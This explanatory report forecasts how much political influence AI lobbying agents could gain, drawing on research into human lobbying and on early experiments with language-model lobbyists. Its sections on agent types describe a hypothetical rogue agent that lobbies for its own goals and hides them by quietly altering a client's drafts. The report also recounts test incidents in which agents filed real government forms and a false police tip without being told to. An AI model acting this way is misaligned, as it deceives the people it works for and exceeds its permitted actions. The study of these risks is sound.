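# How much political influence AI lobbying agents could plausibly acquire

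## What lobbying is and what an AI lobbying agent would be

Lobbying is trying to influence the decisions of legislators or officials, either by contacting them directly or by persuading other people to contact them. In the United States it is a lawful profession, with about 11,700 registered federal lobbyists active in 2018, and courts treat it as speech protected by the First Amendment. An AI lobbying agent would be an AI system that pursues a policy goal by planning and carrying out this work over many steps, with little human direction.

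AI lobbying agents have no track record, so any estimate of how much influence they could acquire is a forecast. One starting point is the record of human lobbying, in which most campaigns to change policy fail and money predicts success only weakly. People disagree about whether that record is still a good guide once the labour costs almost nothing and a machine does the persuading.

### What lobbyists do all day

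Direct lobbying means contacting decision-makers, such as legislators, their aides, or officials at agencies that write detailed rules under a statute. Grassroots lobbying uses advertising, mailing lists or phone drives to prompt voters to press their representatives. When the organiser disguises such a campaign as spontaneous public opinion, it is usually called astroturfing.

Lobbying consists mostly of passing information between clients and Congress, according to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026), a newsletter piece on technology firms in Washington. Lobbyists write policy briefs for congressional staff, propose changes to the definitions of technical terms, and sometimes draft legislation themselves. They also tell clients which members are sympathetic, which committees will have friendly members next session, who might lead a coalition, and which rival company to watch. Dinners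 and favours are part of the popular picture of the job, but a 2007 law and the ethics rules of both chambers effectively ban kickbacks.

Much of this work is reading, drafting and keeping track, which a language model could plausibly do. The rest is harder to automate because it depends on existing relationships. Of Meta's 89 in-house lobbying staff, 73% had previously worked on Capitol Hill, according to cainhillier, and in 2024 the company had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress. Eight of the largest technology firms together spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Some of that money buys monitoring and drafting, which are becoming cheap, and some buys access to former colleagues. The totals do not separate the two, and any forecast of AI agents' influence depends a good deal on the split.

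### The path of a bill

A member of Congress introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee. Most bills die there because the chair never schedules them. If the committee takes a bill up, its members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the House, leaders then decide whether the bill gets a floor vote and on what terms. In the Senate, the rules have long let a large minority hold up most bills by refusing to end debate. The other chamber goes through its own version of this process, and both must pass identical text. The president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Even after a bill becomes law, an agency may have to write rules before the law has much effect, and a court may strike it down.

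Each stage at which somebody can stop the proposal is a veto point. Political scientists call all the advocates who want the same outcome on an issue a "side", whether or not they coordinate. A side that wants to change existing policy is a challenger, and one that wants to keep it is a defender. Veto points help defenders, because a challenger has to get its proposal through every stage and a defender only has to stop it at one.

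Suppose a bill must pass six stages and has a 70% chance of passing each, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A lobbyist who guaranteed its passage at one stage would raise that only to about 17%, while an opponent who blocked it at one stage would reduce it to zero. Real stages are not independent (a bill that the president and both sets of leaders want tends to pass all of them), so the true odds can be far better or worse. But the side defending existing policy generally has a greater chance of winning, which is called the status quo advantage.

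Lobbyists can get around some of these veto points by getting a paragraph into one of the large bills that Congress passes almost every year, such as those that fund the government. The paragraph then does not have to pass each stage on its own. Lobbyists can also seek changes to agency rules, which face fewer veto points than statutes do. Both routes favour narrow, technical requests over sweeping ones.

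Most of the evidence on who wins lobbying disputes is American, including a study of 98 issues in Washington on which the sceptical case relies. These findings may not apply to the European Union, which makes laws differently. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing laws, so lobbyists have strong reason to reach it before it drafts a proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must then both agree. The Council usually needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, and no president can veto the result. Voters do not directly elect commissioners, so lobbyists have less opportunity to gain influence through campaign donations than in Washington.

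### Access, influence and power

"Political influence" can mean at least three things, and a forecast that is reasonable for one of them may be badly wrong for another.

Access is the ability to get a decision-maker's time and attention. It is the easiest of these to observe, since meetings appear in calendars, but it is a weak guide to outcomes because a senator can hear a lobbyist out and still vote the other way. Agents could make requests for attention almost free, but aides would have no more hours in the week, so forecasting access largely means forecasting how offices would ration those hours.

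A lobbyist's influence on a single decision is the chance that it goes the lobbyist's way with the lobbying, minus the chance without it. If a bill had a 60% chance of passing and a campaign raised that to 65%, the campaign's influence was five percentage points, though the client will probably give it more credit. Some influence also occurs before there is a decision to measure. cainhillier argues that lobbyists cannot dictate bills but can narrow the range of options that legislators regard as reasonable.

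Opponents also adapt. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, argue that when a tool gives one side an unfair advantage in an election, the other side tends to have it by the next election. The same should hold for lobbying wherever both sides have organised, but much less so where the people who would lose from a change do not know that anyone is proposing it.

Lasting power is the ability to get one's way across many decisions, despite opposition and changes of government. It seems much harder to acquire than influence on one bill, and it depends on which decisions a group wins as well as how many. The status quo advantage that makes a policy hard to change also protects the new policy once a group has won it. A few victories on questions such as who may oversee an industry or what an AI system may legally own could therefore matter more than a long list of tax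 exemptions. An estimate of lobbying's average effect per issue would not capture this difference.

### Three kinds of AI lobbying agent

Lazar and Cuéllar define AI agents as systems that can independently pursue fairly long and complex sequences of actions towards a goal, revising their plans as new information comes in. In current agents, a language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email or running a search. The software also gives the model information, such as a bill's text or an aide's reply, and keeps notes between steps. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, similarly distinguishes agents more by their capacity to act without continuous human oversight than by the model they use.

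An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose goal it should serve. Principals vary in how much they leave the agent to decide, and Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Task-autonomy is the ability to complete a given task without instruction or supervision. Role-autonomy is the ability to fill a whole job, including deciding which tasks to take on. There is no sharp line between the two, but the terms help to separate three cases that call for different forecasts.

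A *client agent* pursues a goal set by its client. For example, a trade association might tell it to get an exemption into a bill, and the agent works out whom to approach and what to write. Task-autonomy is enough for this. The agent uses its client's money, name and contacts, and any influence it gains belongs mostly to the client, so the question is how much AI adds to the influence of existing interest groups.

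An *open-ended agent* has a budget and a broad aim, such as keeping regulation of an industry light. It decides which bills matter, which consultants to hire and when to accept a compromise. That takes role-autonomy, which Lazar and Cuéllar, writing in 2025, expected to remain limited in the near future. In *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) expected AI to begin by assisting human lobbyists, who might then gradually reduce their oversight of how it assesses policy ideas and what it writes to officials. On this account, a client agent could become open-ended through small steps taken for convenience, even if no one set out to build such an agent and the AI did not seek power.

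A *rogue agent* pursues a goal that no human gave it. The goal might be a by-product of training, or the agent might seek looser rules because they help with whatever else it is doing. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent assigned to write rules that makes cryptocurrency regulation more lenient, because strict regulation would hinder online transactions by itself or other agents. A rogue agent would be seriously handicapped as a lobbyist because it would have no money or legal standing of its own, no one to send to meetings, and a strong reason to hide its goal. Its best position is probably drafting for a legitimate client and slightly changing the wording to suit its own goal. Its influence would then depend on how closely people read its drafts.

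### What agents can do now

Consumer products already have many of the parts an AI lobbying agent would need. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month; they had previously required a $100 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user has left (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). It asks for approval before sensitive actions.

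An agent with those abilities could presumably watch a committee's website, revise a brief when the text of a bill changes, and write to the relevant aides the same evening. It is unclear whether it could do this well enough to change anything. OpenAI's own measure of everyday agent work covers tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, which are quite different from persuading a committee chair.

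*AI and Political Lobbying*, an early essay in the field published on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, used ChatGPT as its benchmark. It discussed flooding inboxes only briefly and focused on a more ambitious system, which would identify the key legislators, find the weakest points in the policymaking process and target them through direct messages, public relations and political bargaining.

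Researchers have simulated parts of this. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agents play the parties that a bill would affect. Each agent chooses whom to convince or ally with, sends a message of at most 150 characters, reads the messages it has received, and then states again whether the bill would benefit or harm it. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), simulated interest groups contact simulated legislators before a vote. Across the four small models compared, more than 60% of the legislator agents cited constituency interests, local industries and employment as important reasons for their votes. But the models behaved differently. Gemma-4-12B-it appeared to imitate human legislators most closely, while Qwen3-14B gave its own interests little weight. If the results depend this much on the model, they are poor evidence about human legislators.

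Nobody seems to have documented a fully autonomous lobbying campaign outside simulation, meaning one in which an agent chose the targets, contacted them and adjusted its plan without a person approving the steps. People have, however, run campaigns with AI tools. Futurism describes one that sent tens of thousands of emails against a southern California plan to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covers election campaigns that used AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Marketing claims about AI lobbying deserve some suspicion. According to 404 Media's *AI Lobbying* coverage, the "AI lobbying" firm LobbyMatic displayed Pfizer, Microsoft and Palantir among its clients, but all three told reporters they had never worked with it.

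The closest example of an AI agent lobbying on its own behalf is a draft response to a request for public comments on AI agent security from NIST, the US standards agency. Comments were due March 9, 2026. In *Response to NIST RFI on AI Agent Security*, Extra Small introduces itself as an autonomous agent and gives its views as one of the agents the proposed standards would cover. A note in Chinese at the top says that "D" must approve the text before submission. The agent therefore needed a person's approval to submit it, and the page itself is the only evidence of how much of the text an agent wrote unprompted.

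Agents have also contacted government bodies without a human asking them to. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed several such incidents, which happened during testing according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). They included visa applications on the State Department's site and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam, according to a New York Times account quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). Anthropic's explanation, as relayed in *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), was that a research model was supposed to fill in a mock government form, but the form failed to load or the model closed it by mistake, and the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. These incidents weren't lobbying, because no policy goal lay behind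 them, but they show that an agent can contact officials without anyone having decided that it should.

This report covers influence through the channels a legal system provides for persuading the people who make its laws: meetings, letters, public comments, advertising and draft text. An agent that used those channels but broke a rule about them, by hiding who paid or posing as a constituent, would still count. The attempts to break into government websites fall outside the question, as do coups, blackmail and bribery.

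## The case that AI lobbyists would win little

People who expect AI lobbying agents to achieve little start from the record of human lobbyists. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence on that record. It followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years and recorded which side got what it wanted. On most issues policy did not change, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. If lobbying generally works this way, a side that uses AI agents to lobby more should not win much more often.

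### How the researchers chose the issues

Earlier studies of lobbying mostly looked at well-known fights or at a few votes in Congress. These are poor samples because the press ignores most of what lobbyists work on, and much of it never comes to a vote. No list exists of everything lobbyists are trying to do, so Baumgartner and colleagues had to build a random sample indirectly.

American law requires organisations that lobby to report the policy areas they work in. The researchers drew from these reports at random, which gave the most active organisations the greatest chance of selection. They interviewed an in-house lobbyist at each organisation and included in the study the most recent federal issue that person had dealt with. An issue that occupied hundreds of lobbyists was therefore much more likely to appear than one that occupied three, but some obscure issues appeared too. The sample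 includes permanent normal trade relations with China, the commercial trade in bear organs, and a workers' compensation dispute that depended on the definitions of "boat" and "ship".

The researchers then asked who else was playing a major part in each issue, and checked the answers against bills, hearings and news coverage. They conducted 315 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and identified 2,221 major advocates on 214 sides. About 40% of them were government officials. The researchers counted a committee chair who pushed a bill as an advocate, for example, because lobbyists mostly work alongside officials who already agree with them.

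The conflicts were simpler than the policies, with exactly two sides on 60 issues and only one on 16. In *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of slides for a university class, Baumgartner (2008) counted 130 sides that wanted change and 84 that defended existing policy.

### What happened to the issues

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
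| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had stayed the same on about seven in ten issues after two years and about six in ten after four. When policy did change, the change was usually significant, which the researchers defined as likely to have a large effect on the people concerned, as with the new prescription drug benefit for Medicare patients. In those cases the challengers tended to get most or all of what they had asked for.

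These failures are stronger evidence than they may seem, because a lobbyist was spending time on every issue in the sample, which excluded ideas that everyone regarded as hopeless. The challengers also persisted. On 62 of the 98 issues, advocates were active both before and after the two-year period in which the researchers first studied them. Bills on 47 of the issues never reached the floor of either chamber, according to Derewicz's *In the lobbies of congress, money matters*.

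Salience did not help much either. The correlation between an issue's salience and policy change was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Policy did change significantly on four of the seven most salient issues, but three of those four were major presidential initiatives, and the press may have covered them because change was already likely. An AI agent that got its issue into the news would therefore not obviously make policy change more likely.

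Veto points explain part of the status quo advantage, but Baumgartner and colleagues found other causes that matter at least as much for AI. The most common obstacle was that nobody with authority was paying attention. More than 40% of the sides' accounts of their problems mentioned a lack of interest or support. The officials who set the agenda had often helped to write the existing policy and were hard to convince that it had failed. Defenders of existing policy could often win just by raising doubts about cost or unintended consequences.

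Each issue also had a community of specialists, sometimes thousands of them, who knew the relevant facts and had heard the arguments. When an advocate brought a new argument, others who knew the subject equally well could point out what it omitted. The researchers call the resulting stability an "information-induced equilibrium". Policymakers in Washington also usually had more information than they could use. This is a problem for AI lobbying, because information and arguments are what language models produce most readily.

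The researchers also tested directly whether clever argument changes the terms of a debate. For each of the 98 issues, they recorded the main arguments at the time of the interviews, then checked in the next Congress whether a new framing had emerged. They found one on only four issues. Three were partial reframings, in which a new argument joined the existing ones, and one was complete. Only one of the four, on taxing internet purchases, seems to have come mainly from a lobby. Shops began to argue that the tax system should treat them and online sellers alike. Officials or legislators introduced the new argument in the other two partial reframings, and a weakening economy caused the complete one.

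The method would have missed slow shifts, such as the growing concern over many years about innocent people on death row. It also could not capture how an issue was framed when it first arose, which may be when a skilled persuader has the most influence. But the interviews suggest why quick reframing is difficult. A lobbyist asks an aide to adopt an argument and take it to the legislator, and an aide who has done so will not welcome a different argument a few months later. An AI agent that tried fifty framings on the same office would probably lose its credibility well before it found the best one.

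### Whether the richer side won

Baumgartner and colleagues collected data on campaign contributions, lobbying expenditure, membership, assets and the number of recent former officials lobbying for each organisation. They compared these with four measures of success. The largest correlation for individual advocates was 0.08, for the assets of businesses.

Comparing individual organisations could be misleading, since everyone on a side gets the same outcome. The researchers therefore added up each side's resources and combined ten measures into a single index. Its correlation with success was 0.08 after both two and four years, and neither result was statistically significant. They conclude that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

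They also compared opposing sides on the same issue. In Baumgartner's revised figures, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side with more campaign contributions or more members won 50%. Connections to officials were a better predictor of winning. The side with more recent former officials among its lobbyists won 63% of the time, and the side with more high-level allies in government won 78%. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, also report the 78% figure, though it rests on only 23 issues. An AI agent could write for a former official or an ally in the White House, but a group does not gain either one by having cheap labour.

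Money predicted so little partly because of counter-mobilisation. When a strong side formed to change a policy, a strong side usually formed to defend it. The correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 on issues where it changed. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance, defined as a gap of at least one standard deviation on the researchers' index.

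The defenders were much richer on seven of those 19 issues, and they kept the existing policy on six of them. The challengers were much richer on the other 12, and policy changed on five. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthier side tends to win when there is a real imbalance. The raw numbers hardly support this for challengers, because policy changed on 42% of the issues where they were much richer and on 40% of all 80 issues in which organised interests faced each other. With so few cases, the counts could easily hide a sizeable effect, but they show no sign of one.

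The other reason is that rich and poor groups often worked together. The correlations between an organisation's resources and those of its allies ranged from 0.05 to 0.31. One issue in the sample was a proposal to let companies make generic AIDS drugs for use in Africa without paying the original manufacturer a fee. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, opposed it, while ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and apparently no paid staff, supported it. PhRMA had few organisational allies and ACT UP had many, so the gap in resources between the two sides was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

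### What predicted success

Simple correlations can hide an effect if, say, rich sides also tend to face a hostile president. The researchers therefore used ordinal logit regressions, which take several factors into account at once. These models suit ordered outcomes, here whether a side got none, some or all of what it wanted. One model covers 63 sides defending existing policy and another covers 107 challengers. The researchers measured a side's resources as its score on the index minus its opponents' combined score. The probabilities below are for two years, with the other factors held at typical values.

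| Situation | Chance that a defender keeps the policy | Chance that a challenger gets at least modest change |
|---|---|---|
| Relative resources at the 20th percentile | 76% | 17% |
| Relative resources at the 80th percentile | 94% | 32% |
| Administration not on the opposing side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration on the opposing side | 29% | 6% |

A well-resourced challenger was nearly twice as likely to succeed as a poorly resourced one, but still failed about two-thirds of the time. A poorly resourced defender did far better than a well-resourced challenger. After four years, the challenger's advantage from resources had disappeared, with the estimated effect falling from 0.72 at two years to 0.06 (standard error 0.22). Perhaps resources speed up some changes that would have happened anyway, or the two-year result was partly luck. The effect for defenders also fell by about half and was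 no longer significant at the 5% level.

For defenders, the administration's position mattered much more than resources. A defender's chance of success fell by 59 percentage points when the administration wanted change, while the gap between a poor defender and a rich one was 18 points. The administration pushed for change on 12 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them within two years. For challengers the two effects were closer, at 18 points for the administration and 15 for resources. But challengers had almost no chance when the administration opposed them. Of the 18 issues on which it actively defended existing policy, only one saw significant change within two years.

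These estimates are less certain than two-digit percentages suggest. The challenger model explains little of the variation in outcomes, and one of Baumgartner's slides is headed "These models don't work very well". The slides also give a smaller estimate of the challengers' resource effect, 0.54 with a standard error of 0.30, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rise from 17% to 32% is probably the best available estimate of how much a large advantage in conventional lobbying helps a challenger, but the true effect could be close to zero or considerably larger.

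### The telephone tax

The campaign to repeal the federal excise tax on phone bills shows that a strong lobby can lose even without an opponent. Congress introduced the tax in 1898, when telephones were a luxury, to help pay for the Spanish-American War. A century later it stood at 3%, raised about $5 billion a year, and funded no particular programme. Phone companies disliked collecting it and had been trying to get rid of it for more than 15 years.

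In early 1999 two trade associations and a large telecommunications company recruited a junior congressman to lead the repeal effort in the House. Nearly 100 groups backed them, including consumer organisations and groups representing Mexican-Americans, who said they had some of the highest long-distance bills in the country. The companies paid for the whole campaign and hired Jack Quinn, a former Clinton White House counsel. The government was running a surplus, repeal was popular, and nobody organised against it. On May 25, 2000, the House passed the bill with only two votes against.

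Senate leaders had other priorities and kept postponing the repeal until the session was almost over. In October its supporters attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the surplus was gone and legislators no longer wanted to give up the revenue, so the repeal died in committee. Opponents of the tax later persuaded the courts to strike it down for long-distance calls.

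An AI agent would probably have added little in 2000. The House was already almost unanimous, so better briefs would not have helped much. An agent might have realised sooner that the Senate calendar was the main danger and looked for a spending bill in the spring, which could conceivably have been enough. But it could not have created more Senate floor time or stopped the economy from slowing.

### From human lobbyists to AI agents

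The sceptical argument can be set out as follows:

1. An AI lobbying agent mainly gives its side more of what lobbying budgets already buy, such as research, drafting, monitoring and contact with offices.
2. Among human lobbies, large differences in budget go with small differences in success.
3. If an agent's campaign starts to look dangerous, the people who would lose from it will join the fight, probably with agents of their own.
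4. The things that most often decide an issue are the attention of a few officials, the administration's position and outside events, and an agent cannot produce more of any of these.
5. So an agent that wants to change policy will usually fail, and many of its successes will be changes that powerful officials already wanted.

If this is right, a client agent working for a large company gives it more of what it already has plenty of. An open-ended agent may choose its issues better, but it has to compete for the same few hours of officials' attention. A rogue agent does worst, because challengers need allies and an agent that hides its goal cannot openly recruit any. A rogue agent could also quietly alter a client's drafts, which the 98-issue study does not cover.

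The argument that AI lobbyists would win little is much stronger for agents trying to change policy than for agents defending it. Defenders should win often, though mostly on issues where their side would have won without them. If a government has few binding rules on AI, an agent lobbying against new ones starts with an advantage because it is defending the status quo. It might change each bill's chances by only a few percentage points, but its side would still win most of the time, and observers could easily mistake the status quo advantage for the agent's skill.

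Cheap agents could also lobby on far more issues than humans do, and so win many times even with a low success rate. But the lobbyists in the study had limited time and tended to choose issues with some prospect of success, so an agent that took up everything would presumably have a lower rate than they did. Congress also has a limited capacity to act. According to Derewicz, members introduce about 8,000 bills in a typical two-year term and pass about 400. If agents doubled the number of serious proposals and Congress still passed 400 bills, the average proposal's chances would halve.

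### How far the record can be trusted

Most of the evidence is correlational, and nobody assigned resources to sides at random. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that lobbies decide how much to commit to an issue partly based on what their rivals are doing. Suppose an extra million dollars raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, but lobbies spend it only where their chances start out five points lower. The data would then show no relationship between money and success, even though the money helped. Lobbyists also look for issues where action already seems likely, which biases the results in the other direction by making money spent on those issues look more effective than it was. We can't tell from the study which bias is larger.

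The resource data are also crude. They describe whole organisations, so a company's lobbying budget counts equally on the issue it cares most about and on one where it did little more than sign a letter. Errors of this kind tend to push correlations towards zero. The sample of 214 sides is also not large. The observed correlation is 0.08, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range for the true correlation of about −0.05 to 0.21. The range would be somewhat wider if it accounted for the link between opposing sides' results. The result is good evidence that money does not decide most issues by itself, but it does not rule out a modest effect.

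Part of that effect may come through government allies. Using the same data, Mahoney and Baumgartner found that officials look at the overall line-up on an issue before they take a leading role, and prefer sides that already have extensive resources and prominent officials behind them. Appeals from a single well-funded group do not move them much. If resources help a side attract officials, and officials help it win, then a model that holds the number of allies constant omits part of the resources' effect. An AI agent could benefit in the same way by making a coalition look strong enough to be worth joining.

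The fieldwork is now more than 20 years old and predates social media. Lobbying has also grown. The book puts federal lobbying at about $2 billion a year, and Derewicz gives $3.5 billion for 2009. Some of the findings may depend on which groups were strong at the time. Business prevailed on nine of the 11 issues where it opposed labour unions, but on only nine of 16 where it faced coalitions led by citizen groups, and that balance could have shifted. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the original 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground. They do not appear to have published any results yet.

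The challengers' record may also have been better than it looks. In a response for the Progressive Policy Institute, Lee Drutman pointed out that the chance of change rose with time, and suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half the issues. Baumgartner told Derewicz that another ten or twenty years might well have shown a lot more change. Supporters of hearing tests for newborns, for instance, pressed the same case for about a decade before Congress funded 22 state grants of roughly $150,000 each.

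An AI agent could very cheaply watch one provision for 15 years and have an amendment ready on the day a suitable bill appeared. Established lobbies already do this, as the 62 long-running issues show, so the gain would go mostly to groups that cannot now afford to keep a lobbyist on one subject for so long.

The choice of issues probably makes lobbying look weaker than it is in some settings. Agency officials were prominent in 80% of the cases, but the sample came from lobbyists who mainly dealt with Congress. Lawyers and engineers who deal with agencies often do not have to register as lobbyists, so purely technical rules are under-represented. John Samples, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, suggested that agency decisions may not attract the broad opposing sides seen in Congress. If so, an AI agent working on an obscure rule would face weaker opposition and might do considerably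 better than lobbyists did on the 98 issues.

The most serious objection comes from Baumgartner and colleagues themselves. Existing policy is the result of earlier lobbying, so a group that had great power in the past should already have most of what it wants. Baumgartner's slides put this as a simple equation:

Policy = Power + E

Here E stands for random events. If this holds in every year, then it also holds for changes from one year to the next:

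Change in policy = Change in power + E

The balance of power between interest groups usually shifts little in four years, so the policy changes in that period would be mostly random. They would look unrelated to wealth even in a country where the wealthy had written every law. Student loans are one of the book's examples. At the time, banks made the loans and collected the fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment, and students paid more than they would have if they had borrowed from the government. If the banks had lost a vote on some adjustment to the scheme, the study would have recorded a defeat for the richer side, although the banks still had most of what they wanted.

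The same reasoning may explain why other researchers, notably Gilens and Page, have found that major interest groups have substantial influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) attributes the difference to a small group of organisations that lobby constantly on many issues and mostly defend what they have already won. Of the 100 businesses that spent the most on lobbying in 2011, 91% were still in the top 100 the next year, up from 76% in 1998–99. Averaging across all lobbies would hide this group's success, and so would looking only at changes in policy.

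How much this weakens the sceptical case depends on whether AI agents would alter the balance of power. If opposing sides adopt similar agents at about the same time, the balance barely changes and the record of the 98 issues remains a fair guide. It is a much poorer guide if one side has capable agents years before its opponents, if agents represent people who have never had lobbyists, or if agents become an organised interest with goals of their own. Baumgartner expects the mobilisation of new interests to change policy, but only in the long term. A new interest would start as a challenger on almost everything it cared about, so four years of failure would be weak evidence about its influence after twenty.

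## The case that AI lobbyists would win far more than human ones

People who expect AI lobbyists to win far more than human ones usually accept the record of human lobbying. But they think that record reflects how scarce and expensive skilled labour has been, and they expect AI to change that. The argument took shape in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A legal researcher, John Nay, and two writers on technology and democracy, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, separately warned that lobbying could be an early way for AI to enter politics.

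### Nay's experiment

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave a language model two tasks that a junior lobbyist might do. The first was to decide whether a bill in Congress was relevant to a company. The model received the bill's title, summary and subject headings, along with the company's description of its business from its annual filing to the US securities regulator. It had to answer yes or no, explain its reasoning, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. If it answered yes, its second task was to write to the bill's sponsor asking for changes.

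Nay had the correct answers for 485 pairs of bills and companies. In most pairs the bill was irrelevant to the company, so a program that always answered no would have been right 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, scored 75.1%, or about 20 more correct answers. The model it replaced scored 52.2%. The newer model looks overconfident, although Nay considered it fairly well calibrated. It gave a confidence above 90 on 433 of the 485 pairs and was right on only 79% of those.

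These scores are now out of date, and Nay put more weight on the improvement from one model to the next than on the scores themselves. Start-ups now sell the same service. Y Combinator (2026), a start-up investor, lists Fed10 as a legislative consulting firm staffed by AI agents. According to YesPress' *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026), a profile that largely repeats the company's claims, the agents read every bill in Congress and all 50 states, classify each as a threat or an opportunity for a client, draft amendments, and work out whom to call. According to the profile, they caught a bill that would have cost one client $10 million a year. But clients need such bills stopped, which is harder than noticing them.

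The letters in Nay's experiment were less impressive than the sorting. One, written for the drug company Alkermes, warmly supported a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices, even though the bill would probably have reduced the company's income. Nay then told the model that the company wanted to avoid regulation and maximise profits, and instructed it to present the company's requests as serving a broader purpose. The second letter still praised the bill but asked Medicare to take account of companies' research, manufacturing and marketing costs when setting prices, which is much closer to what a drug lobbyist would want. Nay did not test whether either letter would persuade anyone.

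Nay's larger worry was that lobbying might be "the first crack in AI influence on public policy". As firms reduced their oversight, policy could drift away from what citizens want, even if no AI system had goals of its own, because automated lobbying pushed in slightly different directions from those people would have chosen. Nay also hoped that AI systems could learn human values from the law, which is a detailed record of what a society has agreed on, but if AI helped write the law, later systems would partly be learning from earlier ones.

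This explains why even a little AI influence on law could matter, but it gives no reason to expect a lot. Nay also conceded that campaign donations arguably have more influence than any of the language tasks in the experiment.

### Small provisions in many bills

Schneier and Sanders argued more directly that the influence could be large. In their view, lobbying well is expensive because it takes decades of experience, which few people have, but AI could supply similar expertise quickly and cheaply. *AI and Political Lobbying* suggests, for example, that a system might look for members of Congress who influence their party's leaders but have a low public profile, so few lobbyists compete for their attention. It could then find the outside group that most affects each member's public positions, and perhaps estimate how large a donation would influence that group.

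Lobbying firms tend to work in a single state because laws and procedures differ so much between states. Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI-assisted firm that tries to place text in every bill moving through Congress, or works in all the state legislatures at once. Winning a state seat often costs tens of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a federal one, so a donor who could coordinate across many districts might get a lot of influence for the money.

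*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published two months later, described the legislative text itself. The political scientist Amy McKay had coined the word "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways readers would not expect. She studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments, and she found that the groups' contributions to senators on the committee improved the amendments' chances.

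Schneier and Sanders think AI could automate most of this. A language model would draft small changes to a bill and predict whether a human reader would notice that they mattered. An economic model would estimate what each change was worth to particular companies. A third system would model legislators, lobbyists and agencies as a network to work out how to get the best changes passed, for instance by estimating whether a contribution of a given size would change a legislator's vote. Such a system might generate millions or even billions of amendments, pick out the few most profitable, and give human lobbyists a plan for each.

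This answers part of the sceptical case well. Strong opponents and well-informed specialists often kept policy unchanged on the 98 Washington issues, but they can't stop a provision that nobody has noticed. If the provision is in a bill that has to pass, it also avoids most veto points, and legislators have little power to get it removed. The companies that wanted to repeal the telephone tax failed even though they had no opponents, but they were asking the government to give up $5 billion a year and needed Senate floor time. Changing one definition might not require floor time or such a large loss of revenue.

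But the plan depends heavily on secrecy, which AI may make harder to keep. An agent working for a trade association could read every amendment about as cheaply as another agent could write one. Large companies would probably pay for this, so hidden provisions would work best against people who have nobody reading bills for them, such as consumers or the founders of future companies. Human lobbyists already use the method. Schneier and Sanders describe a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted commercial use of school students' data. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it, and they wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

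The economic model is also a weak point, because it is hard to estimate what a change of wording is worth to a company. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that turning legal text into usable financial information is an open problem. If the estimates are noisy, the few amendments rated highest out of a billion will tend to be those whose value the model has most overestimated.

They also concede that human lobbyists would still have to provide the access and money that AI cannot, so they expect AI mainly to strengthen people who are already rich and influential. Companies selling AI lobbying seem to agree about access. Locke, a start-up that calls itself an "AI-native government affairs firm", combines its agents with in-house human lobbyists. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, established lobbyists use AI for research and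 early drafts, but veterans don't expect it to replace in-person meetings any time soon.

### What Schneier and Sanders have added since 2023

Sanders and Schneier's later work, *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), gives reasons to think that legislatures will become easier targets. It cites research showing that state legislatures with fewer resources copy more of their bills from other states and from lobbyists. Sanders and Schneier also expect American laws to become more detailed. In one study they cite, major federal laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government, and divided government has become the norm. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned a doctrine that had given agencies broad power to fill gaps in statutes, so Congress now has more reason to write the details itself.

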